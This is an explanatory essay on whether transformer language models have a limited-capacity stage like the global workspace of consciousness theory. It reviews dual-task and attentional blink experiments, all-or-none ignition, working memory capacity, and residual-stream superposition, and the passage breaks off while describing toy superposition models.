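# Limited capacity, competition and bottlenecks in transformer computation

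## Workspace theory and the parts of a transformer

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind made of many specialised processes works as one system. The psychologist Bernard Baars published it in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neuronal version. According to the theory, the specialised processes run in parallel and share a global workspace. The workspace can hold very little at any moment, but whatever it holds is available to all the processes.

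Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, also have a shared store to which many components contribute, though engineers chose that design because it makes deep networks easier to train. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), reported a common observation that standard language models do not seem to have a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), argued from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that something close to a workspace does exist in them. A shared store alone would not be enough to show that a transformer has a workspace, because the theory's workspace is also small and contents have to compete for it.

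### Specialists, a stage and a broadcast

*The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002) traces workspace theory to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work in computer science on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of a whole mind. Newell and his co-workers showed that specialised sources of knowledge could together solve problems that none of them could solve alone, if they shared a workspace. Baars connected this finding with consciousness, which Newell's group had not done.

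In a passage included in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), Baars likens the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. A blackboard has limited space, but everyone in the class can read it, and a station sends one programme to a whole population. Baars and Franklin (2003) later described the workspace as a fleeting memory whose focal contents go out to many specialised, unconscious networks. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) summed up the original model more strictly, saying that only one coalition of processors sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment. A coalition can have several members, so a single content may combine several features, such as a face, its name and the place where it appears.

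Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed how the brain might implement this. Their specialists, or modules, are circuits that each handle one kind of information automatically. Reading a word and keeping one's balance both take complex computation but can happen without attention, while subtracting 8 from 21 takes very little computation but requires effort. On this account, people need the workspace when a task combines steps in a way that no existing pathway does, however simple each step may be.

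The workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, which let modules that aren't directly connected access each other's contents. Dehaene and Naccache expected at least five families of circuit to take part, for perception, motor control, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. They explained verbal report by the workspace's connections to the motor and language systems. When a person multiplies 32 by 47, the work is divided between the workspace and the modules. The person is aware of the goal and the main steps, such as multiplying 2 by 7, but not of how they get the answer to 2 times 7.

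In this model, only one subset of workspace neurons can be active at a time, because inhibition silences the rest. The workspace also has no fixed borders. Dehaene and Naccache held that amplification makes information available where it already is, in its original format. They rejected the idea of a central theatre where the information must appear again for an inner audience. Researchers therefore cannot find a workspace in a transformer by looking for a separate component in the wiring diagram. The same vectors could carry both workspace contents and everything else.

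### Access and experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness." Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Block worried that neuroscientists were measuring access consciousness and mistaking it for phenomenal consciousness. They usually counted a person as conscious of a stimulus if the person could report it, but someone might have an experience and forget it too quickly to do so.

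Blindsight is a clear case of information that drives one kind of behaviour without being accessible for other uses. Dehaene and Naccache describe patients with damage to the visual cortex who say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet move their eyes to objects there more accurately than they would by chance. But these patients never start a visually guided action in the blind region on their own, and researchers get the good performance only by forcing a response.

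The same distinction applies to language models, without reference to experience. Language models count the characters in a line of text because this helps them predict where the line will break. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this count normally stays outside the J-space, the part of a model's activity that encodes what it is poised to put into words. The count enters the J-space when a task explicitly requires it. The model has the information in both cases, but only the second provides evidence that it can report the count or reason with it.

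Researchers disagree about whether access brings experience with it. Dehaene and Naccache hold that the supposed further problem of experience will disappear once scientists have explained in enough detail how conscious information is processed. In a separate response to the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long say they are highly uncertain about experience in language models, even on the most favourable reading of the evidence for access. One of their reasons is that experience may depend on living tissue. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Researchers can look for a limited stage without knowing whether the system has experiences, because a bottleneck concerns only access and how information flows.

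### Four conditions for a workspace

Butlin, Long and a larger group of co-authors, in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), described a method for applying theories of this kind to machines. The assessor starts from a neuroscientific theory, derives indicators from it, and uses them to adjust a degree of confidence about a particular system. For global workspace theory there are four conditions, which Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long restate in their 2026 commentary:

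1. Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems, each capable of sophisticated work of its own, that operate in parallel.
2. Bottleneck: the subsystems connect to a workspace of limited capacity, which implies a narrowing in the flow of information and a mechanism of selective attention.
3. Global broadcast: information in the workspace goes to all the modules.
4. State-dependent selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace holds now, so that the workspace can direct the modules through a complex task.

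Global broadcast requires feedback, because the modules that process the input must also receive what the workspace holds. The first two conditions don't require this, since a network could meet them with information flowing only from input modules through a limited-capacity workspace to output modules. State-dependent selection then lets the workspace's current contents influence what enters it next. For example, a traveller who remembers that the train leaves at six looks at the clock next, because the remembered time has made the clock relevant.

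Transformers fit some of these conditions badly, or at least unclearly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no obviously separable input processors, and that the broadcasting they observed happens within a single pass through the network, without the loops that sustain it in a brain. Butlin and colleagues add that a model may consist of many circuits, more or less entangled, that differ greatly in sophistication. In such a system, it is hard to say what sending information to "all modules" would mean.

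The bottleneck condition is easier to examine by itself, and asking whether transformers have a limited stage means asking about this condition and the competition it implies. The workspace counts as limited if it holds less than the modules feeding it can produce together, whether its capacity is one item or a hundred. The modules' contents then compete for space, and some are left out.

### One token's path through a transformer

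A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which are realistic figures for a fairly small model. This example follows the last token, "is".

The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It first looks up the embedding of "is", which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector that each position carries through every layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Its length, 4,096 in the example, is the model's width. At the start it encodes little more than the token's identity. The model must also represent word order, either by adding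 position information at this stage or by building it into attention.

Each layer then makes two additions to the stream:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + feed-forward

Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and both added terms are vectors of the same width. In the most common arrangement, the attention part runs first and the feed-forward part takes the updated stream as its input. Each part works on a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. This keeps the calculations stable as the stream grows and makes the relative sizes of the numbers matter more than their overall scale.

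Attention is the only part of a standard transformer layer that moves information between positions. A layer has many attention heads, perhaps 32, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", a head compares the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, giving each position a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, converts the result back to full width and adds it to the stream. A head at "is" might give most of its weight to "France" and so copy information about the country to "is".

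The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix to produce a longer vector, often about four times the width, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In the example, the feed-forward part of a middle layer might respond to the combination of "capital" and "France" by adding a component that stands for Paris. In some or all layers, a mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many feed-forward sub-networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run and add their weighted outputs to the stream.

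Since every layer only adds, the stream at the top of the network is a sum:

x(final) = embedding + all the attention outputs + all the feed-forward outputs

Layer 6 and layer 30 can both use a result that layer 5 wrote to the residual stream, unless a later component adds a vector that cancels it. In this respect the residual stream resembles Baars's blackboard. However, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so nothing layer 20 computes can reach layer 5 at the same position.

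After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce a score for each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then chooses one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. If it chooses "Paris", it adds that token to the text and makes no further use of the probabilities of the other 99,999. The embedding of "Paris" starts a new residual stream at the next position, and the procedure repeats.

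Besides the chosen token, the program keeps the keys and values of every earlier position in memory, in the key-value cache, because attention heads at the new position need them and would otherwise have to wait for them to be computed again. If each head in the example has its own keys and values, each position adds 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers to the cache, or about 262,000. (Many current models share keys and values among heads, which makes the cache smaller.) But each layer reads only its own cache entries. Layer 5 at the new position can use what layer 5 computed at the earlier positions, but not what layer 30 computed there. A conclusion that first forms in the late layers can therefore reach the early layers only through the chosen token.

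### Where the limit could lie

Four parts of the transformer restrict the flow of information by design. The width is the most general restriction, since everything the layers share at one position has to fit into the same 4,096 numbers. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to one position must give less to others. An expert router restricts processing by sending each token to only a few experts. Sampling is the most severe restriction, because it reduces a full set of scores over the vocabulary to a single token.

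The bottlenecks in a transformer limit different things, and narrowness alone does not make any of them a workspace. Each attention head sets its own weights, and another head in the same layer may weight the same positions quite differently. The width of the residual stream constrains every component that uses it, but 4,096 numbers might hold a great many contents at once.

A fifth possibility is a limit created by training rather than by the architecture. A network might use only a small part of a wide stream for contents that it can report and reason with, and leave the rest to automatic processing. Dehaene and colleagues interpret the evidence from Claude this way. In their view, the original architecture doesn't separate modules from a workspace and training doesn't explicitly promote the division, but it appears because it is useful for flexible planning. Researchers cannot confirm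 or rule out such a limit from the architecture alone, so they have to measure it in trained models.

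## Why workspace theory requires a limited stage and a competition

The brain's wiring is massively parallel and gives no obvious reason why a person should struggle to do two simple things at once. Researchers who look for a limited stage in a trained network face the same problem. Psychologists found the human limit through behavioural experiments, in which they gave people two tasks in quick succession or showed them something unexpected while they were busy. These experiments are the main reason workspace theory has a small stage and a competition to enter it.

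### Two tasks in quick succession

Most people need only a few hundred milliseconds to press a key to report whether a tone was high or low, and they can identify a letter just as quickly. If the letter appears very soon after the tone, they respond to the tone about as fast as usual but respond late to the letter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. On the standard account, as in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, people can select only one response at a time, while perception and movement mostly run in parallel with other work.

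Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, divided each task into perception, decision and response, and assumed that only the decision stage is limited to one task at a time. Suppose these stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds in both tasks, and the letter appears 100 milliseconds after the tone. The person has perceived the letter 200 milliseconds after the tone, but the decision about the tone lasts until 300, so the decision about the letter has to wait 100 milliseconds. The response to the letter therefore comes 500 milliseconds after the letter appears instead of 400. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds earlier, the wait grows by 50 milliseconds.

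The model also predicts that blurring the letter so that perception takes 50 milliseconds longer should not delay the response, because the letter would have had to wait anyway. A harder decision should delay the response by the full extra time the decision takes. Sigman and Dehaene tested the model with a number-comparison task. They independently varied the notation of the numbers, the distance between them and the complexity of the response, and found that the effect on response time depended on which stage each change affected.

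In another effect, the attentional blink, people miss the second item altogether. They watch a rapid stream of items, such as letters with an occasional number among them, and report the numbers at the end. They often miss the second number if it appears within about half a second of the first, but they usually report it if it follows the first immediately. The report isn't timed, so a queue of key presses cannot explain the failure.

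*A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period* (Marti, Sigman and Dehaene, 2011) reports a single experiment that produced both effects. Participants heard a tone of 1,000 or 1,100 hertz and then looked for a Y or a Z in a stream of letters that changed every 100 milliseconds. The target letter came 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone, or not at all. Participants had to respond to the tone and to any target letter as fast as they could. A trial counted as blinked if the target letter appeared and the participant did not respond to it.

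The same stimuli produced a late response on some trials and no response on others. Between the two shortest gaps, each millisecond earlier that the letter appeared added about one millisecond to the response time, as expected if the tasks were processed in a strict queue. Participants also missed the letter more often on trials where they were slow to respond to the tone, except at the longest gap.

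Marti and colleagues also recorded the magnetic fields of the participants' brains. Activity at about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter occurred on time however busy the person was, and some of the earlier activity differed between target letters and distractors even when the person missed the target. Activity at about 430 and 550 milliseconds came late when the letter had to wait, and shrank sharply when the person missed it. The latest activity involved large areas of the frontal cortex. They proposed that a sensory trace of the letter fades while it waits for a central "router", which connects stimuli to responses. In their account, the letter is processed late if the router finishes with the tone before the trace is gone, and is missed otherwise.

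The recordings come from ten people, partly because the team needed participants who blinked. All 18 people with usable behavioural data showed the delay, but six of them blinked on fewer than 10% of trials at the shortest gap. Later research has also complicated the idea of a strict queue. The recordings in *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* showed two tasks running in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 milliseconds, the processes for the first task became shorter, and those for the second became longer or started later. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, found that people also have to prepare actively for each task, so some of the slowdown from doing two tasks may come from reorganising between them.

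It is also unclear how early the limit begins. In an experiment by Lien and colleagues, described in *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, people heard a tone and then read a word. A brain response that reflects the word's meaning was smaller and later when the word closely followed the tone. This suggests that the interference affects how people process meaning, not just how they choose a response. According to *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink*, the blink affects detection and discrimination separately, so some of what looks like one bottleneck may be several.

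### Missing what is in plain view

People can also miss something large that stays in view for several seconds. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed observers a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. A person in a gorilla suit walked among the players for about five seconds, and roughly half of the observers did not notice. Observers who counted passes by the team in black were more likely to notice the gorilla, which was also black, so the task influenced which unexpected things people noticed.

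Dehaene and colleagues attribute this failure, called inattentional blindness, to the limited capacity of the workspace. But the experimenters asked about the gorilla only after the video, so some observers may have seen it and forgotten it, which is Block's worry about using report to measure experience. The experiment also doesn't show how many things an observer could have followed, so it is better evidence that attention selects what people can report than for any particular capacity.

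### All-or-none entry

A limited stage could admit contents by degrees, so that a person still processing a first target would see the second faintly. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, tested this by asking participants to rate the visibility of words on a continuous scale during the attentional blink. Participants used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it or did not detect it at all.

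In a March lecture, Dehaene (2026) reviewed recordings of brain activity from a related experiment. Responses to seen and unseen targets were the same for about the first 180 milliseconds, then diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds. The later activity, at about 430 to 580 milliseconds, was all-or-none. Dehaene and his colleagues call this sudden, self-amplifying change ignition.

An average across trials cannot show that a response is all-or-none. A brain that responds fully on half the trials and not at all on the rest has the same average response as one that always responds at half strength. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) therefore examined how much responses varied from trial to trial. If perception is all-or-none, this variation should peak near the threshold of hearing, where the same sound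 is sometimes heard and sometimes not. Gradual perception should produce no such peak, even if average activity rises steeply.

Twenty participants listened to vowels in continuous noise, identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. Near the threshold, their ratings fell into two groups, one around 0% and one above 50%. A gradual model best fitted scalp recordings of electrical activity for the first 250 milliseconds, and an all-or-none model fitted best for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. When participants reported not hearing the vowel, the activity stayed at the level recorded for silence, however strong the vowel was. When they did hear it, the activity increased with the strength of the sound. So entry into the workspace can be all-or-none while the content that enters varies in intensity.

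Reporting a sound requires a decision, and that decision could create a sharp divide that perception lacks. Sergent and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same participants while they did unrelated tasks and ignored the sounds. The brain response most closely tied to reporting disappeared, but the all-or-none pattern remained. The pattern also predicted whether participants, when interrupted and asked, would say the sound was on their mind. This is good evidence of a threshold in hearing, but each trial had only one sound to detect, so the experiment did not test whether two contents exclude each other.

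Not everyone accepts the all-or-none account. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, compared ways of asking people to report what they saw, and contrasted the 2004 result with arguments that perception varies continuously in clarity, with faint states at its fringe. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, also reopened the question. Windey and Cleeremans (2016) describe growing evidence for a gradual transition with several stages. The neuronal version of workspace theory predicts all-or-none entry, and some experiments support this prediction well, but researchers don't agree that it holds for all perception.

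### How a network can produce one winner

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, simulated a network that selects contents in this way. When a task requires effort, its workspace neurons become active, mobilising some specialised processors and suppressing others.

The researchers applied the model to the Stroop task, in which a person names, for example, the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red. *Apophatic science*, a paper on computational models of consciousness, describes the inputs as four nodes for colour words and four for colours. The network had to respond to one set while the other interfered, and it learned to do so after a period of errors much like the one people show.

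Besides inhibiting their rivals, active workspace neurons strengthen their own activity, and together these two mechanisms give the workspace a single winner. A toy version with two contents, A and B, shows the effect. Each content has an activity between 0 and 1, which changes at every step according to this rule:

new activity = 1.2 × own activity − 0.8 × rival's activity + input − 0.1

The numbers are chosen for illustration and do not come from the 1998 model. If the rule gives a result below 0 or above 1, the activity stays at that limit. Suppose both contents start at 0, and A has an input of 0.30 and B an input of 0.28:

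| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A's tiny advantage more than doubles at each step until B is inactive. The rule also creates a threshold: a content with no rival stays at 0 if its input is below 0.1 and grows to 1 if its input is above 0.1. Once A has reached 1, it stays there even without input, and B then needs an input above 0.9 to get started. The workspace therefore needs a way to remove a winner that is no longer useful. In the 1998 model, the workspace also receives signals about vigilance and reward, which can change what it holds.

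Competition doesn't always produce a single winner. If self-amplification is lowered from 1.2 to 0.5 and inhibition from 0.8 to 0.2, with the same inputs, A settles at about 0.30 and B at about 0.24. Without a rival, A would reach 0.40 and B 0.36. Each content weakens the other, but both remain, and their activity changes smoothly with the input. The all-or-none result depends on strong self-amplification and strong inhibition. The 1998 model shows that these mechanisms are enough to produce a single winner, but its connections were designed to do so, and its success doesn't prove that the brain uses the same mechanisms.

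### One item, four slots or a shared resource

Workspace theorists usually speak of one content at a time, whereas researchers on working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking, tend to give higher numbers. In 1956, George Miller estimated seven items, plus or minus two. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued for about four when people can't rehearse the items or group them into larger familiar units, called chunks. For example, the letters F, B and I form one chunk for anyone who knows of the FBI.

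Researchers often estimate capacity by showing people some coloured squares, hiding them, and then asking whether one square has changed colour. Suppose there are N squares and the person has stored K of them. The chance that the tested square is among them is K/N, and in that case the answer is correct. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with some probability g. The rate of correct "changed" answers, H, and the rate of false alarms, F, are then:

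H = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

F = (1 − K/N) × g

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the guessing term and gives K = N × (H − F). If a person sees eight squares, reports 70% of the changes and falsely reports a change on 20% of the trials without one, the estimate is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2), or four squares.

This calculation assumes that people store a square properly or not at all, as if memory had a fixed number of slots. In a 2014 review, Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays argued instead that working memory is a limited resource that people can divide among any number of items, remembering each one less precisely as the number grows. In the simplest version, precision (one divided by the variance of the errors) is inversely proportional to the number of items, so the typical error grows with the square root of that number. Going from two items to eight would double the typical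 error.

Experimenters compare these theories by asking people to pick a remembered colour from a continuous wheel, which shows how far off each answer is. Errors increase when people remember two items instead of one, which is hard to explain if they have four slots with equal and unchanging precision. Supporters of slots reply that when there are few items, several slots can hold copies of the same one, which improves precision. They also point out that with many items, some answers look like guesses. Supporters of a shared resource answer that precision varies from item to item, and that very imprecise memories produce answers that look much like guesses.

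Both sides have to examine the full distribution of errors, because an average can't distinguish a mixture of exact memories and guesses from a set of equally vague memories. Averaging causes a similar problem in attention research. According to the review *Visual attention*, it can make a single focus that lands in different places on different trials look like a divided one.

Slots and a shared resource both imply a limited capacity that items compete for when there are too many. They differ over whether an item can get in partially, which evidence of a small capacity doesn't settle. The number of items that fit is also uncertain. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with a human working memory of three or four slots. That figure is compatible with a workspace that holds one content at a time if the slots hold parts of that content, or if working memory keeps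 a few items ready and the workspace takes them in one at a time.

### Reasons for having a limit

Several researchers have asked what a mind might gain from a small stage. One suggestion is that it keeps action coherent, since a person can't walk through two doors at once and has to settle on one. But this explains a limit on actions better than a limit on information, because a mind could consider a hundred facts in parallel and still choose one door. It also doesn't explain the experiment with tones and letters. Participants answered the tone with one hand and the letter with the other, so their hands could have given both answers promptly.

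Coordination gives a stronger reason for the limit. If workspace neurons mobilise some processors and suppress others, as in the 1998 model, two unrelated contents could produce conflicting instructions. The eyes might turn towards a cup while the hand prepares to pick up a pen. A single content gives all the processors the same object to work on. That content must be consistent, but it can be large. A detailed plan for making tea, with the cup, the kettle and the next three movements, could coordinate the whole system. If coordination is the purpose of the limit, unrelated contents should compete more than the parts of a single scene.

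Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen developed a different explanation in a 2021 review of the limits on cognitive control. A network learns new tasks faster when it can reuse representations from old ones, but tasks that share a representation interfere with each other if they run at the same time. For example, reading a colour word and naming an ink colour both use the names of colours, so a person who tries to do both at once may confuse them. Separate representations would avoid the conflict, but the network would have to learn more from scratch. If the benefit of faster learning outweighs the interference, a control system that allows few tasks at once sensibly prevents the confusion, and the limit doesn't need to come from a shortage of neurons.

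This explanation applies to artificial networks as naturally as to brains, and it makes the testable prediction that two tasks should interfere more when they share more. But it doesn't require a workspace, because many small conflicts in different parts of a network would also make the network worse at doing two things at once. The explanation explains the delay between tones and letters only if the two tasks share something other than their senses and hands, such as the router that Marti and colleagues proposed. If a language model shows interference, researchers therefore still need to find out whether different pairs of tasks compete for the same thing.

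### Part of the theory or a fact about brains

These reasons explain why a limit could be useful, but not whether a system without one could have a workspace. One answer is that the limit is part of what the theory means. Dehaene, quoted in *Apophatic science*, says the conscious representation is "whichever representation, at a given time, wins the competition" for access to the workspace. If everything in the system entered the workspace, nothing would win, and the theory could no longer explain the difference between what people can report and what they process without awareness. Applying this standard to Claude, Dehaene and Naccache accept that its J-space has a limited capacity, but they consider competitive, all-or-none entry not yet fully demonstrated, although newer analyses of Claude include some ignition-like results.

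The other answer is that human experiments show how one kind of brain implements a workspace, and a different system might do it differently. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, writing for the research organisation Eleos AI in 2026, agree with Gurnee and colleagues that many of the theory's architectural requirements "may be idiosyncratic to humans". Their examples are separate modules and the broadcast of the same information to every module, which they describe as uncertain and probably idealised even for the human brain. They are not particularly concerned whether language models meet all the requirements.

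However, they don't dismiss the capacity limit. They distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream, which has shared mechanisms that determine what enters and what effects it has. They would expect the signs of a stream to include limited capacity and competition for entry that is influenced by the stream's current contents. Without such signs, each representation might become accessible independently of the others, in which case the system would have no single stage.

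The two answers are closer than they seem, because they concern different parts of the limit. Any version of workspace theory needs selection, since its central claim is that some contents become widely available and others do not. But the theory doesn't require a capacity of one item or four, or that entry take a quarter of a second. A sharp threshold is central to the neuronal version, but Baars's comparison with a blackboard doesn't depend on one, since writing on a blackboard can be faint.

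### Four tests for a limited stage

The experiments, the 1998 model and the recent commentaries together suggest four tests for comparing the parts of a transformer. This is a working list, and no published standard sets out the tests in this form.

1. Scarcity: the stage holds few contents at once compared with what the system processes. Estimates for people range from one to about four items.
2. Rivalry: admitting one content weakens or excludes another. A tone that delays or hides the letter after it does this.
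3. All-or-none entry: a content gets in fully or not at all, with a threshold between. The two groups of audibility ratings near the threshold of hearing are an example.
4. Shared gate: one and the same selection decides what many downstream processes can use. Marti and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the brain activity that came late with a delayed response also faded when people missed the letter.

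To test scarcity, an experimenter counts what the stage holds and estimates what the rest of the system is processing. To test rivalry, the experimenter adds a second content and keeps everything else about the first the same. Testing all-or-none entry involves gradually increasing the strength of the input and examining individual trials. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images at different levels of contrast, to see whether its J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. A brain's response to the same input varies from trial to trial, but a transformer does essentially the same computation each time, so the experimenter has to supply the variation. To show a shared gate, the experimenter must find that at least two different uses of a content, such as reporting it and reasoning with it, gain or lose it together. Showing only that the content can be reported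 is not enough.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the toy model with weaker connections, the contents show rivalry without all-or-none entry. A network could also have hundreds of small competitions, each with a clear winner, and still lack a shared gate because each winner reaches only one process.

Every physical system is finite, so finite size alone is not enough to pass any of the four tests. Suppose the control room of a power station has 200 dials for 200 sensors, and each engineer watches the dials that concern their own work. The room has no space for a 201st reading, but nothing is scarce because it already shows everything the sensors measure. When one needle rises, the others stay where they are. Each needle moves smoothly with its sensor, and no common selection determines what the engineers can use. With the same sensors, the room would pass all four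 tests if a single screen replaced the dials, showed only the most urgent reading above an alarm level, and was what every engineer worked from.

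## How many contents the residual stream can hold at once

The residual stream is the part of a transformer most like a shared screen. Its width, 4,096 numbers in the example model, limits how much it can hold at once, but how tight that limit is depends on how the network uses the numbers. A stream this wide can have directions for millions of different contents, as long as only a few are active at once.

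### Verdicts from the wiring

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 with the conditions of workspace theory. They began with the case that the models meet these conditions. The residual stream could be a bottleneck because it has fewer dimensions than the attention and feed-forward layers that write to it and read from it. Later attention heads can use its contents to influence processing at other positions, which resembles broadcast. What each layer adds also depends on what the stream already holds, as state-dependent selection requires.

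However, they doubted that the stream's width is a bottleneck, because the stream has as many dimensions as the input to the system. They considered the transformer's lack of loops a more fundamental problem. Each layer's output reaches only different, later components, so no module sends information to the stream and later receives it back. The stream doesn't broadcast to all modules if each belongs to a single layer, and it isn't separate from them if they extend over many layers. They concluded that there was only a "relatively weak case" that such models have any of the theory's indicator properties.

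The objection about width should compare the stream with what the layers write to it, since the layers play the part of the modules that feed a workspace. At the start, the 4,096 numbers at "is" only have to identify one token out of 100,000, which takes about 17 bits. By the middle layers, they also have to carry what the network has computed about the grammar, the topic and the country.

Under the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a doubtful bottleneck can slightly raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, but it doesn't settle the question. The evidence has changed since 2023. In their 2026 commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long discuss capacity in terms of how many representations are active in Claude, without using the stream's width. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI,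 calls the findings in Claude a partial answer to the worry that transformers have no competition for a limited bottleneck.

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint, also judges models by their design, but it requires more than a narrow channel. To meet its marker for limited capacity, a system must admit only k items to the workspace in each cycle, systematically exclude others when it admits one, and set priorities when overloaded instead of degrading arbitrarily. The preprint treats the residual stream as the candidate workspace and rates GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek "Weak" on this marker, because a transformer has no explicit rule that commits k items. Adding tools and memory does not change the rating.

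"Weak" means that there are some signs of the property, but they are brittle, inconsistent or open to another explanation. The preprint reports high confidence in the rating for three of the base models and low confidence for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek has published technical details of its design. The ratings are based on the general transformer architecture, but the preprint's own checks for the marker include looking for signs of overload in performance and testing whether they shift when the capacity changes, which would take experiments. The ratings are therefore good evidence that nobody designed a limited stage into these models, but a network could still learn one in training.

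*Associative Transformer* (2023) describes a network deliberately designed with a bottleneck, which in some image experiments selects 512 tokens from a pool of about 32,800, or one in 64. A standard residual stream has no such selection step, and each layer adds its output regardless of what the stream already contains.

### More writers than dimensions

The description of the stream as a communication channel comes from a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and later work such as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) has adopted it. Elhage's group pointed out that far more neurons write to the channel than it has dimensions. In the example model, the feed-forward part of each layer has 16,384 neurons, four times the stream's width. The 32 layers together have 524,288 neurons, or 128 per dimension. Halfway up the network, half of these neurons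 have already written to the stream and the other half have yet to read from it.

The residual stream would be a severe bottleneck if every neuron had an independent value to send for every token. But the capacity it needs depends on how many neurons contribute at once, just as the number of lines a telephone exchange needs depends on how many people call at the same time. If only a small fraction of the neurons contribute at a given token, the stream may have room for all their outputs.

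The components might also crowd into the same few directions, which would narrow the channel in practice. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how a small change in a layer's input alters its output, and separated the part that passes through from the part the layer contributes. In most cases, the directions in which one layer acted most strongly were nearly unrelated to those of the next. The exception was the middle layers of OLMo, an open language model, where training had raised the alignment to 3.8 times its baseline. So neighbouring layers mostly don't compete for the same directions, though the measurement doesn't show how many contents the stream holds.

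### Overlapping directions

A feature is a property or concept, such as "the text is about France" or "this word is inside quotation marks", that a network represents by a direction in the stream. A component writes a feature by adding a vector that points in the feature's direction, and a stronger feature gets a longer vector. A later component reads the feature by multiplying the stream by the same direction, number by number, and adding up the results. This sum, the dot product, measures how far the stream extends in that direction.

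If all the feature directions are at right angles, reading one feature gives exactly its strength, whatever other features are active. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Three features, A, B and C, can have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −0.5, so each active feature of strength 1 takes 0.5 from the reading of each of the others:

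| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, a component can ignore the negative readings and recover A perfectly. When A and B are active together, it can still detect both, but each appears at half its strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, so the two-dimensional stream can't hold all three features at once even though it has a direction for each.

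The component needs a nonlinear step to discard the negative readings. Neural networks often use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding a small negative bias before this step also removes weak positive interference.

### Networks that learn superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether networks learn to store features in this way. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover it:

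h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, W contains one direction for each feature, h is the compressed vector, b is the bias and x′ is the network's reconstruction. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers also gave the features different importance, so errors on some counted more than errors on others. For comparison, they trained a linear version of the network without the ReLU.

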